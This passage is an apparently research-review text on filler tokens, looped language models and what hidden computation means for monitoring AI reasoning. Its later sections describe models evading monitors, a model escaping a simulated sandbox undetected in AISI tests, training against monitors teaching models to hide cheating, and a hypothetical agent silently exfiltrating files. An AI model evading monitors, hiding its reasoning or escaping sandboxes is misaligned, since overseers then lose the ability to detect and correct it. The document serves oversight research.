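In the first row, the vectors at the filler positions are the same whatever the two factors are, so the gain can't come from computing partial products or doing any other work on the problem at those positions. Baherwani and colleagues suspect the gain comes from a change in attention or the shift in positions.

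### The activation-shift explanation

In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism that doesn't require the model to work on the question at the filler positions. They put rows of symbols such as slashes between the instructions and the question, and let models write out solutions to maths problems. The gains were mostly small. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 72.3% to 74.6%.

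In the first layer, each token of the question gives a little attention to the slashes and correspondingly less to everything else. Since all the slashes have nearly the same value vector, the attention output changes in a simple way:

new output = λ × old output + b

Here λ is slightly below 1, and b is a nearly constant vector from the slashes. The result then passes through the layer's MLP, which processes each position separately. Shi and colleagues report that fewer of the MLP's activations are then close to zero. They found that digits and operators have especially many near-zero activations, and suspect that the shift makes these tokens more useful to the model.

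To test the idea, they left out the slashes and directly pushed near-zero activations in the first layer away from zero. On MATH-500, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 72.4% to 73.4%, while slashes raised it to 75.0% and question marks lowered it to 69.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the direct change raised the score from 43.0% to 45.8%, and meaningless tokens raised it to 44.9%. These results show that changing activations can produce gains of similar size, but they don't show that the slashes work this way. They also chose the best-performing length for each kind of symbol, which tends to exaggerate such small gains.

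Unlike the experiments on DeepSeek V3, these put the filler slashes before the question, so the model can't work on the question at those positions. When Shi and colleagues put the slashes after the question, accuracy fell to zero because the model kept writing slashes. That result is little evidence about whether filler after the question could be useful, since Brauer and colleagues prevented the problem by ending the prompt with "Answer:".

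A constant shift can't explain the transplant results in DeepSeek V3, because it would be the same for both questions and would not favour the donor's answer. It fits the blocked-filler results in Qwen3-235B better, since the blocked positions supply the same vectors every time. But that filler comes after the question, so it can't change how the model reads the question. Any shift would have to act on the few positions between the filler and the answer, and no one has tested whether it does.

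### Which explanation fits which task

The best-supported explanation depends on the model and the task:

| Model and task | Best-supported explanation | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, additions and equations | work on the question at the filler positions | a test of whether the gain disappears when the filler can't read the question |
| Kimi K2, two-fact addition; both models, letter position | the same, based on readouts alone | transplants |
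| Qwen3-235B, counting variables | probably some work on the question | evidence that the model uses what the probes find |
| Qwen3-235B, multiplication | a general effect on attention, positions or activations | a test that separates these |
| Smaller models, slashes before the question | possibly a shift in activations | evidence that the slashes help through this shift |

Outside researchers can't record activations from Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-6 Astra. The effects of the filler's position and length suggest that these models process the question at the filler positions, but no one has published readouts like those for DeepSeek V3.

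The logit lens only reveals what resembles a token in the vocabulary, so better readouts would not settle every case. Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose hidden steps are a number, a city or an element, so that there was something definite to find. The lens would miss a calculation carried out through attention patterns or stored in directions that don't correspond to any token. A set of probabilities over several candidates has no single token either, and a plan or an intention would be visible only if related words happened to appear.

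The decoder can also miss a value it should find. Its second stage removes whatever is common to many questions, and when the filler consists of numbers, it may remove numbers that the model is using. With ten counting tokens, Haiku's first ten guesses included both atomic numbers 90.6% of the time without this stage and 79.1% of the time with it.

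## How similar are pacing and filler-token computation?

In both pacing and filler-token computation, a network keeps computing while its visible output makes no progress on the task. The two differ in the kind of computation and in its origin. The Sokoban agent is more like a language model that runs the same layers several times for each token than like one reading a row of dots.

| | Pacing in Sokoban | Filler tokens in language models |
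|---|---|---|
| Resource gained | serial depth | parallel width |
| Who starts it | the agent, unprompted | usually an experimenter, through the prompt |
| What trained it | reward, despite a penalty for every step | no known direct incentive |
| What happens inside | the network extends and revises one plan over time | intermediate values appear at several positions within a single pass |

### More time or more room

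A cycle of four moves sends the DRC(3,3)'s state through 36 more layers, and each can build on the one before. Four filler dots add four positions to every layer of a transformer but don't add any layers. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore treat padding and looping as separate resources. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) also points out that pause tokens take up space in the model's context, while repeating layers doesn't.

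Pacing and filler tokens also differ in their effect on memory. The DRC(3,3) holds 192 numbers for each of the 100 squares, or 19,200 in all, and updates them at every tick. Pacing gives the agent more time to work with these same numbers. Each filler dot gives DeepSeek V3 a new vector of about 7,000 numbers in every layer, which later positions can use, but the dots don't let the model compute more steps in sequence.

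Each of these resources suits the way its system fails. A Sokoban plan may be incomplete because the two ends of a route haven't met yet, and only further ticks can join them. DeepSeek V3 usually recalls both facts in a two-fact sum and then fails to add them. Its 60 or so layers should be enough for one addition, so lack of depth is probably not the problem.

The agent starts pacing by itself, mostly while its plan is still poor. In filler experiments, researchers usually fix the number of dots in advance and use it for easy and hard questions alike. When Brauer and colleagues had Kimi K2.5 write its own filler, they gave it instructions and examples, but it produced the requested filler in only 71% of its attempts. If it left the filler out mainly on questions it could answer anyway, that would suggest it uses filler when it needs to.

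The reward explains the agent's habit fairly well, since agents that could stand still at a lower penalty learned to do that instead of walking. DeepSeek V3 had no reward for using dots, but ordinary training may have prepared it indirectly. When a transformer learns to predict a word, training also adjusts the computation at earlier positions, because the prediction uses their keys and values. Baherwani and colleagues note that reinforcement learning on answers alone affects filler positions in the same way. A model might learn to use the many commas, line breaks and stock phrases in ordinary text to prepare for later words. This is a guess, but it would explain why dots can help without special training.

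The DRC stores its plan in the same squares from tick to tick, so it can revise a decision, as it does when a route runs into a wall. A later filler dot can't revise an earlier one this way, because information in a language model passes only from earlier tokens to later ones.

### Language models that loop

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a language model that gains depth much as the Sokoban agent does. The model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters and three parts. A prelude P of two layers turns the text x into vectors e, a core R of four layers runs r times, and a coda C of two layers turns the result into probabilities p for the next token:

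e = P(x)

s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)), for i = 1 to r

p = C(s(r))

The middle line has the same form as the DRC's update, which also combines the old state with the input at every repetition. With 32 loops, the computation is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers deep, although the model stores only eight layers. *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) treats the number of loops as a setting that users can adjust when the model runs. Each loop adds computation and delay but no parameters.

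Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn with a random number of loops for each batch of text, 32 on average, so that it would work at many depths. They needed three attempts. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, and it predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. Providing extra computation evidently doesn't ensure that a network learns to use it.

The final model improved with more loops. On an easy set of school science questions, it scored 35% with one loop, 57% with four, 66% with eight and 70% with 32. On GSM8K, where it also wrote out its steps, it solved none of the problems with one loop and 35% to 42% of them with 32, depending on how strictly the researchers matched the answer's format. Comparing against one loop exaggerates the benefit, because Huginn rarely trained with so few loops. A better comparison is with a twin model that used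 the core only once throughout training. After 180 billion tokens of text, the twin solved about 2% of the GSM8K problems and the looped model solved 9% to 10%.

The number of useful loops depends on the question and the prompt. On harder science questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no solved examples, after about 20 with one example, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples. Geiping and colleagues also let the model stop when another loop hardly changed its prediction. It then used 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics, so the number of loops doesn't simply depend on how difficult people find a question.

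Huginn starts each token from a new random state, whereas the DRC carries its state from one game step to the next, which matters for pacing. When Geiping and colleagues instead started each token from the final state of the previous one, Huginn needed one or two fewer loops. It could reuse finished or unfinished work this way without being trained to.

### What the extra loops do

In Huginn, the state settles at a fixed point for many tokens. For some, such as a number in a maths problem, it moves in an orbit. For others it drifts steadily in one direction, and Geiping and colleagues suggest the model could use this drift to count loops. None of these patterns is known to represent anything comparable to a route on a Sokoban board.

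Newer studies suggest that many looped models do little that resembles gradual planning. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) tracked eight models from loop to loop. In six of them, 76% to 89% of answer tokens were already final after the first loop, and later loops mostly increased the model's confidence in those tokens. Huginn was the exception, with only 33% of its tokens final after one loop. It took 8 to 11 of its 16 loops to reach 90%.

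Problem difficulty had little effect on this behaviour. The number of times a model changed its leading token differed by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest levels of a mathematics benchmark. In Sokoban, by contrast, levels with longer solutions need more thinking steps. Huginn again behaved more like the agent. On arithmetic, its changes per token rose from 1.3 to 1.7 as the numbers grew from one digit to three. The averages may hide some effect of difficulty in the other models, because a written solution contains many routine words, and a few decisive tokens could need many loops without changing the average much.

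Olszowiec and colleagues also measured how well each loop predicted the next token of a mathematics problem:

| Model | Effect of more loops |
|---|---|
| Huginn | accuracy rose from 45.4% to 62.0%, with most of the gain by loops 8 to 10 |
| Ouro-1.4B, trained with four loops | best at loop 3 or 4, then fell from 60.5% to 58.0% by loop 6 |
| Ouro-Thinking, tuned for written reasoning | usually best at loop 1 or 2 |

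In the smaller Ouro-Thinking model, later loops corrected 7.0% of first guesses and changed 9.1% from right to wrong. These scores measure how well a model reads a problem, not whether it solves it, so more loops could still help with the solution. The results still resemble the Sokoban agent's in one respect, because the agent can also solve a level after a few thinking steps but fail it after many.

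Other work helps explain why further loops may add little. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that the state often settles into a cycle, passing through the same series of values in every loop. After that, another loop changes nothing. Each loop also tends to repeat the stages that an ordinary model goes through once. The added depth may still be useful, since *From Growing to Looping* (2026) finds that looped models rely more on their late layers than a comparable ordinary model does.

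Looped models thus share the agent's serial depth, but unlike the agent, they usually run for a number of loops set by a person or a fixed rule. Some have a trained exit gate, which predicts when to stop. In experiments by Olszowiec and colleagues, Ouro's gate signalled a stop three to four loops after the model had settled on its token, and the gate of another model, LoopUS, did so about 17 loops after. If a gate's output counts as a decision about whether to keep thinking, the decision is often to continue even though the choice of token no longer changes.

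### Replacing idle text with blanks

In Sokoban, replacing a cycle with the same number of thinking steps usually left the agent's later play unchanged. The equivalent test for a language model would be to replace text that seems to contribute nothing to the answer, such as a second restatement of the question, with the same number of blank tokens. If accuracy stayed the same with the blanks but fell when the text was deleted, the text would have served as computing time.

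Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, padded concise solutions to the length of wordier ones with fluent text that contained no reasoning. For six models, the padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 percentage points. A fuller explanation of similar length beat the padded version by 2 to 25 points. With ordinary explanations, the models therefore benefited mainly from what the additional words said rather than from the extra length.

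The experiment does not entirely rule out an effect from extra computing time. The concise solutions already laid out the steps, so there may have been little left to compute, and fluent but irrelevant text may distract a model more than dots do. The researchers also supplied all the text, whereas the Sokoban test replaced something the agent was about to do on its own.

Wang and Reid's main experiment avoids that last problem. They sampled many solutions from each of 25 models and paired short and long ones that followed the same plan, the longer being at least 1.5 times as long. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer solutions to competition problems were 0.5 points less accurate. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill family was the only one whose longer solutions to these problems were more accurate, by 1.9 points. Wang and Reid then labelled the extra text without knowing which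 solutions were correct. Restating and elaborating never distinguished correct long solutions from incorrect ones, but checking did in some models.

If redundant words served as computing time, restating should have helped at least a little. It may still help in some places and hurt in others, which an average would hide. A substitution test could separate these cases, but a deletion test can't. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), for example, cuts written reasoning short or removes single steps and checks whether the model still answers correctly. If the model succeeds without a step, it needed neither the step's content nor the token positions it occupied, but a failure doesn't show which of them it needed, or whether it needed both.

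*Think Clearly* (2025) reports that redundant stretches of reasoning receive little attention from the marker that ends the reasoning, and uses this to find text to remove. This is some further evidence that the model doesn't rely on these stretches for its final answer, since it would probably attend to them more if it did. They could still contribute indirectly, through the sentences that follow them.

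Baherwani and colleagues came closest to a literal substitution. They gave Qwen3-235B two questions and scored only its second answer. Accuracy was the same with a single random token as with the whole first piece of reasoning, so the model wasn't using the length of that reasoning to compute.

### Changing the price of delay

Agents trained with a lower penalty for NOOPs stood still more and walked in circles less. In the closest experiment with language models, Galashov and colleagues trained Gemma to request pauses through a "don't know" output. In one version, each further step multiplied the credit for a correct prediction by 0.99. With this discount, the model requested clearly fewer pauses, and its predictions were only slightly worse.

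The model also tended to pause longer after plural nouns such as "players" and "systems", where the next word is hard to guess, than after fragments such as "didn", where it is nearly certain. Even without a discount, the model didn't use every pause available. So a language model can learn to use extra computation where it helps, and to use less when pauses are penalized more heavily. But Galashov and colleagues designed an output for requesting pauses, whereas the Sokoban agent had to learn to use ordinary moves to gain extra computation.

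Baherwani and colleagues tested a price on ordinary text. In another version of the two-question task, Qwen3-235B received the reward

R = (1 if the second answer is right, otherwise 0) − n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two pieces of reasoning. The researchers wanted to see whether the model would move work on the second question into the first piece. It could also reduce the penalty by just writing more. With n₂ at 300 tokens, lengthening the first piece from 100 to 900 tokens cuts the penalty from 0.75 to 0.25.

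After the researchers added a monitor, the model filled the first piece with lengthy reasoning about the first question. Deleting this piece didn't lower accuracy on the second question, but deleting the second piece did. Training had produced a lot of text that didn't help with the scored answer. This text changed in response to training incentives, but it didn't serve as computing time.

A test that varies penalties therefore needs to be paired with a substitution test. The case for pacing in Sokoban rests on both, since thinking steps replace most early cycles. A closer copy of the NOOP experiment would give a reasoning model a blank token with a smaller penalty than a word and vary the difference during training. If the model replaced some of its words with blanks and stayed equally accurate, those words had probably been giving it more time to compute.

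### Measuring progress during idle stretches

The Sokoban agent's plan improved somewhat faster during cycles than at matched moments outside them. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, made a related measurement in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained probes to predict each model's final answer from its activations while it was still writing, and compared the probes with a monitor that read only the text.

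On easy questions that mainly require recall, the probes could detect the answer far earlier than the monitor could, and the models kept writing after their answer was settled. Stopping the models once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, at similar accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it saved up to 30%, and the models' answers seemed to develop as they wrote.

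The redundant text on easy questions is almost the reverse of pacing, because these models keep writing after their answer is ready, whereas the agent tends to circle before its plan is ready. However, Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probes showed large shifts in the model's belief. Text such as "wait" may therefore accompany real changes in belief, but this doesn't show that the word provides time for them.

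Researchers could copy the Sokoban test by comparing, at the same stage of the response, how much a probe's reading improves per token in repetitive stretches and in stretches where the model does new work. The test makes little sense for a supplied row of dots, because the model processes all of them at once. It suits looped models much better. Huginn, for example, becomes more accurate from loop to loop without producing any new output.

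All these experiments concern written answers. In a language model agent, the closest equivalent to a Sokoban cycle would be an action that changes nothing, such as reopening a file the agent has just read. The added tokens could help by giving the model more time to compute, but the repeated contents could also help as a reminder. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to replace the second copy with the same number of blank tokens.

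### Does the Sokoban result carry over?

The main reason to expect something similar in language models is that the pacing emerged from training without anyone designing it. Training could produce it because some moves left the task unchanged, the network kept computing during them, and the benefit of a better plan could outweigh the delay. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to reach correct answers can meet all three conditions. Taufeeque and colleagues themselves compare the agent's adaptive use of computation with the recent gains from letting language models reason for longer.

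Developers also have a reason to encourage computation without written reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues explain that current hardware processes supplied text more efficiently than it generates new text one token at a time. A model that did more of its computation on supplied tokens might therefore be cheaper to run. Baherwani and colleagues expect developers to train models to do this, in which case the behavior would no longer be accidental.

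The Sokoban network has 1.29 million parameters and DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion, about 520,000 times as many. Size alone is a weak objection to the comparison, since larger networks can learn habits that small ones learn. The evidence for pacing also comes from one game and a few closely related networks. The reliance on one game is a more serious objection, because hasty moves are unusually harmful in Sokoban. In a task where most mistakes can be undone, training would be less likely to favour a delay before acting.

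The plan's spatial form also limits which methods researchers can apply to language models. They could measure the Sokoban agent's progress because each part of its plan corresponds to a square and a direction. A language model's unfinished answer to an open question has no such mapping. Methods that worked in Sokoban might therefore miss a similar behavior in a language model, so failing to find it would be weak evidence that it is absent.

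The most important difference is that the DRC is designed to carry its whole state forward, so it can continue its computation where it stopped even after a pointless move. An ordinary transformer can't continue a long chain of steps through a fixed filler token such as a dot, but it can by writing down intermediate results, which the Sokoban agent can't do. A language model that needs more computation can therefore usually do better by writing useful words than by writing filler, and training for correct answers should favour the useful words.

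That advantage shrinks when training penalises long or revealing text, but such pressure doesn't automatically produce hidden computation. In both two-question experiments, training raised Qwen3-235B's reward in easier ways. Pacing seems more likely to carry over to a looped model that keeps its state between tokens and learns from reward when to stop. Such a model would gain depth from waiting, as the Sokoban agent does, without having to write anything.

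## What do both findings imply for reasoning that leaves no readable trace?

Both findings imply that an overseer can't tell from a model's visible output how much computation the model has done or what it was about. Ordinary language models still have to write something down to solve long problems, and the overseer can read that. But models can do more and more without writing, and researchers have tried reading their activations mainly on simple tasks.

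### What an overseer may want to know

According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, monitoring should reveal whether a system makes mistakes, attempts unauthorised actions or pursues a strategy that nobody approved. When computation leaves no text, an overseer may want to know whether it occurs, what it is about, and whether it changes the outcome.

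| What the overseer wants to know | Evidence | Pacing | Filler tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does extra computation occur? | outside | thinking steps replace most early cycles | gains depend on the filler's length and position |
| | inside | the plan improves during cycles | values that the model had to work out appear at the dots |
| What is it about? | outside | presumably the level on the screen | presumably the question in the prompt |
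| | inside | future box moves, by square and direction | numbers, elements and cities |
| Does it change the outcome? | outside | the agent solves more levels with thinking steps | accuracy rises, on average |
| | inside | edits to the plan redirect boxes | transplanted dots shift the answer |

Evidence on one of these points doesn't settle the others. For example, filler tokens improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication even though the model did no work on the question at the filler positions.

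The outside evidence in the table comes from experiments, and someone who watches a single run learns much less. They see an agent walk in a circle, which may be a mistake, or a model output a row of dots, which may have made no difference to its answer. To find out more, they would have to rerun the level with thinking steps or ask the question again without the dots.

Evidence from outside the model is weakest at showing what the computation is about. In the experiments this seems obvious, because each prompt contains one question and each Sokoban board contains one puzzle. But an agent working through a long document with several instructions could be computing many different things.

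### Ordinary text gives a model the same room

Banning filler such as dots or counting would not prevent unreadable reasoning, because any text gives a model positions at which to compute. Each token in a written solution to a maths problem adds a position in every layer, just as a dot does, so a 1,000-token solution provides ten times as many positions as a row of 100 dots. The model needs these positions to work out its next words, but it could also use them to compute something unrelated and retrieve the result later through attention. Nobody knows how much capacity is left over for this.

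Reasoning that leaves no readable trace is a possibility, and researchers have observed only parts of it. In DeepSeek V3, the first of two atomic numbers was easiest to read at an ordinary word, the label "Filler:". Boppana and colleagues could read a model's final answer from its activations while the model was still writing as if undecided. In July 2026, Baherwani and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.5, when given filler, could meet a second arithmetic goal that its output didn't mention, without becoming less accurate on its main task.

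No one has shown a model writing about one problem while working, unprompted, on another that matters. Baherwani and colleagues say they don't claim filler would evade a monitor in a realistic case of misbehaviour. When they trained Qwen3-235B on pairs of questions, it raised its reward in easier ways than hiding work in the first answer. In a related experiment in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports the model's safety tests, the model had to solve a maths problem on the side without alerting a monitor. Astra solved such problems, but a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions always detected this. That monitor had been told to look for irrelevant maths, which an overseer in practice would not know to do.

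Silent computation differs from steganography, in which a model hides information in its choice of words. Baherwani and colleagues recount that Roger and Greenblatt trained models in 2023 to encode reasoning steps in text that looks normal to a reader. A coded word re-enters the model at its first layer, so it can carry a result forward and lengthen the chain of reasoning. Silent computation at the position of an unrelated word can't lengthen the chain this way. If an overseer rewords the text before the model continues, some codes will break, but the new text will still have about as many positions for silent computation as the old.

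### Why long problems still need writing

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, make the best-known case for reading what models write. They include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and AISI. Part of their case is that models need to write in order to solve hard problems:

1. A transformer can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it outputs a token.
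2. On a problem that takes more steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back.
3. Models learned to write from human text, so they mostly write these results in ordinary language.
4. An overseer can therefore read at least part of the reasoning on any problem that is long enough.

The filler experiments support the first two steps. Even with 1,000 filler numbers, Astra solved only about a quarter of the problems in the hash task, which requires serial reasoning. If filler could replace written steps, it should have helped most on this task.

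Work on monitors also supports the argument. Emmons and colleagues, whom Brauer and colleagues cite, argue that models struggle to evade monitors without substantial help when the task requires written reasoning.

The argument doesn't cover short problems, though. A model doesn't need to write down a decision that takes only a few steps. Brauer and colleagues cite an example from Chen and colleagues, who put hints to the answer into prompts and found that, in many settings, reasoning models mentioned using them less than 20% of the time. Using a hint takes almost no computation, so the model doesn't need to mention it. Many harmful decisions, such as not reporting a failed test, might be just as short.

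Even a model that needs to write out some of its reasoning may not need to write anything suspicious. For example, an agent moving a company's files to a new server might also intend to copy some of them elsewhere. It has to list the folders, sizes and passwords for the legitimate job anyway. Once it has written that list, choosing a second destination may be a short enough step to do without writing it down. Whether the plan appears in the text then depends less on the difficulty of the whole task than on the difficulty of the part that would reveal the plan.

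The third step of the argument depends on training. In Ramji and colleagues' work, a model learned to reason in a code of 64 initially meaningless tokens that a person couldn't read. These tokens provide serial depth as ordinary text does, so the first two steps hold for this model, but the conclusion fails. According to Brauer and colleagues, Baker and colleagues found that heavy training against a monitor can teach a model to keep cheating while writing reasoning that the monitor accepts. Korbak and colleagues themselves warn that monitorability may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

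The small uplift from filler tokens is also easy to misread, because it measures only what a model gains from extra positions. An overseer needs to know how much the model can do in total without writing out its reasoning.

### How much models can do without writing

Researchers express this total as a no-CoT time horizon. They estimate how long a skilled person would need to solve problems of varying difficulty, then find the solving time at which the model succeeds half the time without written reasoning. The horizon measures how difficult the problems are, not how long the model runs.

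Greenblatt estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon on maths problems at about 3.5 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every nine months. A language model estimated how long the problems take humans, so the minutes are approximate. The trend is more reliable than any single value, because if every estimate were twice the true time, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same.

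AISI has since measured a much higher value. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's study, puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about 40 minutes of work for a strong competition student. No model AISI had previously tested exceeded about six minutes.

If t is the number of months since the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Greenblatt's trend predicts a horizon of

H(t) = 3.5 × 2^(t/9) minutes

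The trend predicts about seven minutes for Astra's release in early September 2026 and wouldn't reach 40 minutes until the middle of 2028. Greenblatt and AISI used different problems and different estimates of human time, so the exact size of the gap isn't very reliable. But AISI's own figures also show a more than sixfold increase over earlier models.

Some of this jump may not be real. AISI cautioned in Astra's system card that the model might have seen some of the test problems in training, which would inflate its horizon. Both Greenblatt's figure and AISI's come from mathematics, where a trained model may recognise a type of problem and skip steps that a student has to work through. The type of problem matters a lot, as Astra's poor result on the hash task shows, so a 40-minute horizon in mathematics doesn't mean that Astra could silently plan 40 minutes' worth of sabotage.

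The increase in models' ability to reason silently is probably unintended. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and text written by other models affect monitorability. Models whose pretraining gave them lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, could do more without written reasoning. draganover (2026) collected further evidence for this relationship in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and called on all leading developers to publish theirs.

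A plausible reason is that pretraining directly rewards this ability. To predict the number after "Mozart's age at death plus 93 is", a model has to recall the age and add 93 before it writes anything. Lowering perplexity is a central aim of pretraining, so developers can't simply stop pursuing it to protect monitorability.

### What monitors caught in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, found that monitors that read a model's reasoning outperformed monitors that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Both results fit the argument from necessity, because a model that writes more exposes more of its intermediate steps.

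According to the Russian business magazine Инк, OpenAI found in earlier work that a fairly small model with long reasoning can sometimes match a stronger model with short reasoning. In those cases, developers can choose the small model because it is easier to monitor. But it uses more computing power, which gives a company with millions of requests a reason to choose the stronger one.

Monitoring is also less reliable if a model can choose what its reasoning reveals. Researchers measure this ability, called controllability, by telling a model to leave certain things out of its reasoning or to write it in a certain way. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at this, and that they became worse with more training after pretraining and with more time to think. By autumn, the picture had changed. In Astra's system card, OpenAI gives these results for reasoning of 750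 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Reasoning that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase controllability. The reinforcement learning finding seems to conflict with the March result, though the effect may well depend on the model and how developers train it.

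A model's control over its reasoning is only an indirect sign of danger. In some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors, according to Инк. AISI also found that recent models could omit specified content from their reasoning more reliably than older ones, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI explicitly told the models to omit the content, so its tests don't show how often they would do so unprompted.

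AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from pre-release tests that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

In one experiment, AISI tested a monitor that had access only to models' actions. The researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor detected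 nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

When a model's reasoning is missing or uninformative, an overseer has only its actions to go on. The monitor couldn't read Mythos's reasoning, so these escapes don't show that Mythos planned them silently. The monitor did best on complicated escapes, which probably also require the most planning. Short, simple misbehaviour is therefore the hardest to catch in both a model's actions and its reasoning.

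According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that agents shortened their reasoning considerably when told about a monitor. Shorter reasoning removes evidence, but it also leaves the model with fewer written results and fewer positions for silent computation. A model can therefore write less without losing accuracy only on tasks it could largely do without writing, and the rising time horizons suggest that the number of such tasks is growing.

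The decline in monitorability may be partly reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) add a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one. It improved monitorability in all three models they tested, whose reasoning had become less monitorable, for example through training that compressed it. The method makes a model write down more of what influences its answer, but it can't guarantee that the model does no other, unwritten computation at the same positions.

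### Reading activations as a complement

If the text is uninformative, an overseer with access to the model can look at its activations. Brauer and colleagues decoded most of the hidden values at the filler positions, and they argue that monitorability depends on the whole computation, not just the text. Baherwani and colleagues also expect that monitoring activations could detect filler computation that a text monitor would miss.

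This is an advantage over reading text, but each task had a definite hidden value to find. Outside overseers would also need the developer's help to read the activations of Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

A goal is harder to recognise than a number. If a decoder finds the words "server", "copy" and "password" while an agent is moving files, the agent could equally be doing its job or stealing data. The decoder shows which concepts are active, but an overseer also wants to know what goal they serve. No one has tested whether the filler decoder can identify goals. Baherwani and colleagues point to a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, which showed that other interpretability methods can recover some hidden objectives that monitors of written reasoning miss.

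A language model's plans pose a similar difficulty, because they lack the square-by-square form of the Sokoban agent's plan. When an agent negotiates a contract or writes software, there is also no simple record of its later moves to train a probe on.

No one has tested the decoder on a model trained to resist it. According to Baherwani and colleagues, Fang and Marks used the logit lens to reconstruct the hidden reasoning of a model that had learned to reason in a cipher, but that training didn't reward the model for defeating the lens. If developers penalised a model whenever a decoder found suspicious reasoning, the training might remove that reasoning, or it might teach the model to store it where the decoder can't find it. Baker and colleagues saw the second outcome with written reasoning.

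False alarms would limit even a good decoder. Suppose one run in 10,000 contains a hidden plan, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of harmless runs. In a million runs, it would catch 90 of the 100 plans and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so less than 1% of its alarms would be real. The same problem arises for any rare behaviour. Such a detector would be more useful for deciding which runs to examine more closely than for blocking actions by itself.

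That closer examination could include a causal test, much like the transplants used for sums. After an incident, investigators could rerun the model with altered activations at the suspicious positions and see whether its decision changes. Doing this for every run would take too much computing power, but it could establish whether the hidden content mattered in a particular one.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews and a research review. It treats activations as one source of evidence alongside written reasoning, actions and communication between agents. It concludes that existing methods mostly work on today's systems, but that newer ones are not yet mature enough to make up for what overseers are likely to lose.

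### What looped architectures would change

The argument that long problems require written reasoning depends on the assumption that a model can take only a limited number of steps between written tokens. A looped model can take more steps, and a model that also carries its internal state from token to token has no fixed limit.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends a measure of this, which it takes from Google DeepMind. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of computation that a model can carry out without passing through readable text. Counting in layers gives a rough idea of the differences:

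| System | Opaque serial depth in layers |
|---|---|
| 60-layer transformer, with or without 100 dots | 60 |
| Huginn with 32 loops, new state for each token | 132 |
| Huginn with 32 loops, state carried across 100 uninformative tokens | about 12,800 |
| Sokoban agent over 30 game steps | 270 |

Looping alone roughly doubles the limit in this comparison. Carrying the state forward raises it much more, because every further token, even a dot, then adds 128 layers. Filler would then provide serial depth as well as width, so a model could work through a long problem without writing any of it down. It might not learn to do so, since extra loops added little in several of the looped models that Olszowiec and colleagues tested. But overseers could no longer rely on the architecture to prevent it.

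OpenAI attributes the fall in Astra's monitorability mainly to greater capability rather than to its architecture, which reportedly includes loops. However, OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps. Experts interviewed by AISI disagreed about whether models that reason entirely in their internal state will replace those that reason in text.

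Redwood Research wants companies to report the opaque serial depth of their models regularly, with outside verification. The reports would cover internal prototypes too, since a company can more easily drop a design early in development. To protect trade secrets, a company could state the depth as a multiple of a published model's depth. The measure doesn't fully capture unreadable communication between agents, because they could pass parts of their KV caches to one another while adding little depth.

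Researchers can read much of the Sokoban agent's recurrent state, so reasoning in a recurrent state can be at least partly readable. But that network is tiny, and they still can't fully explain it.
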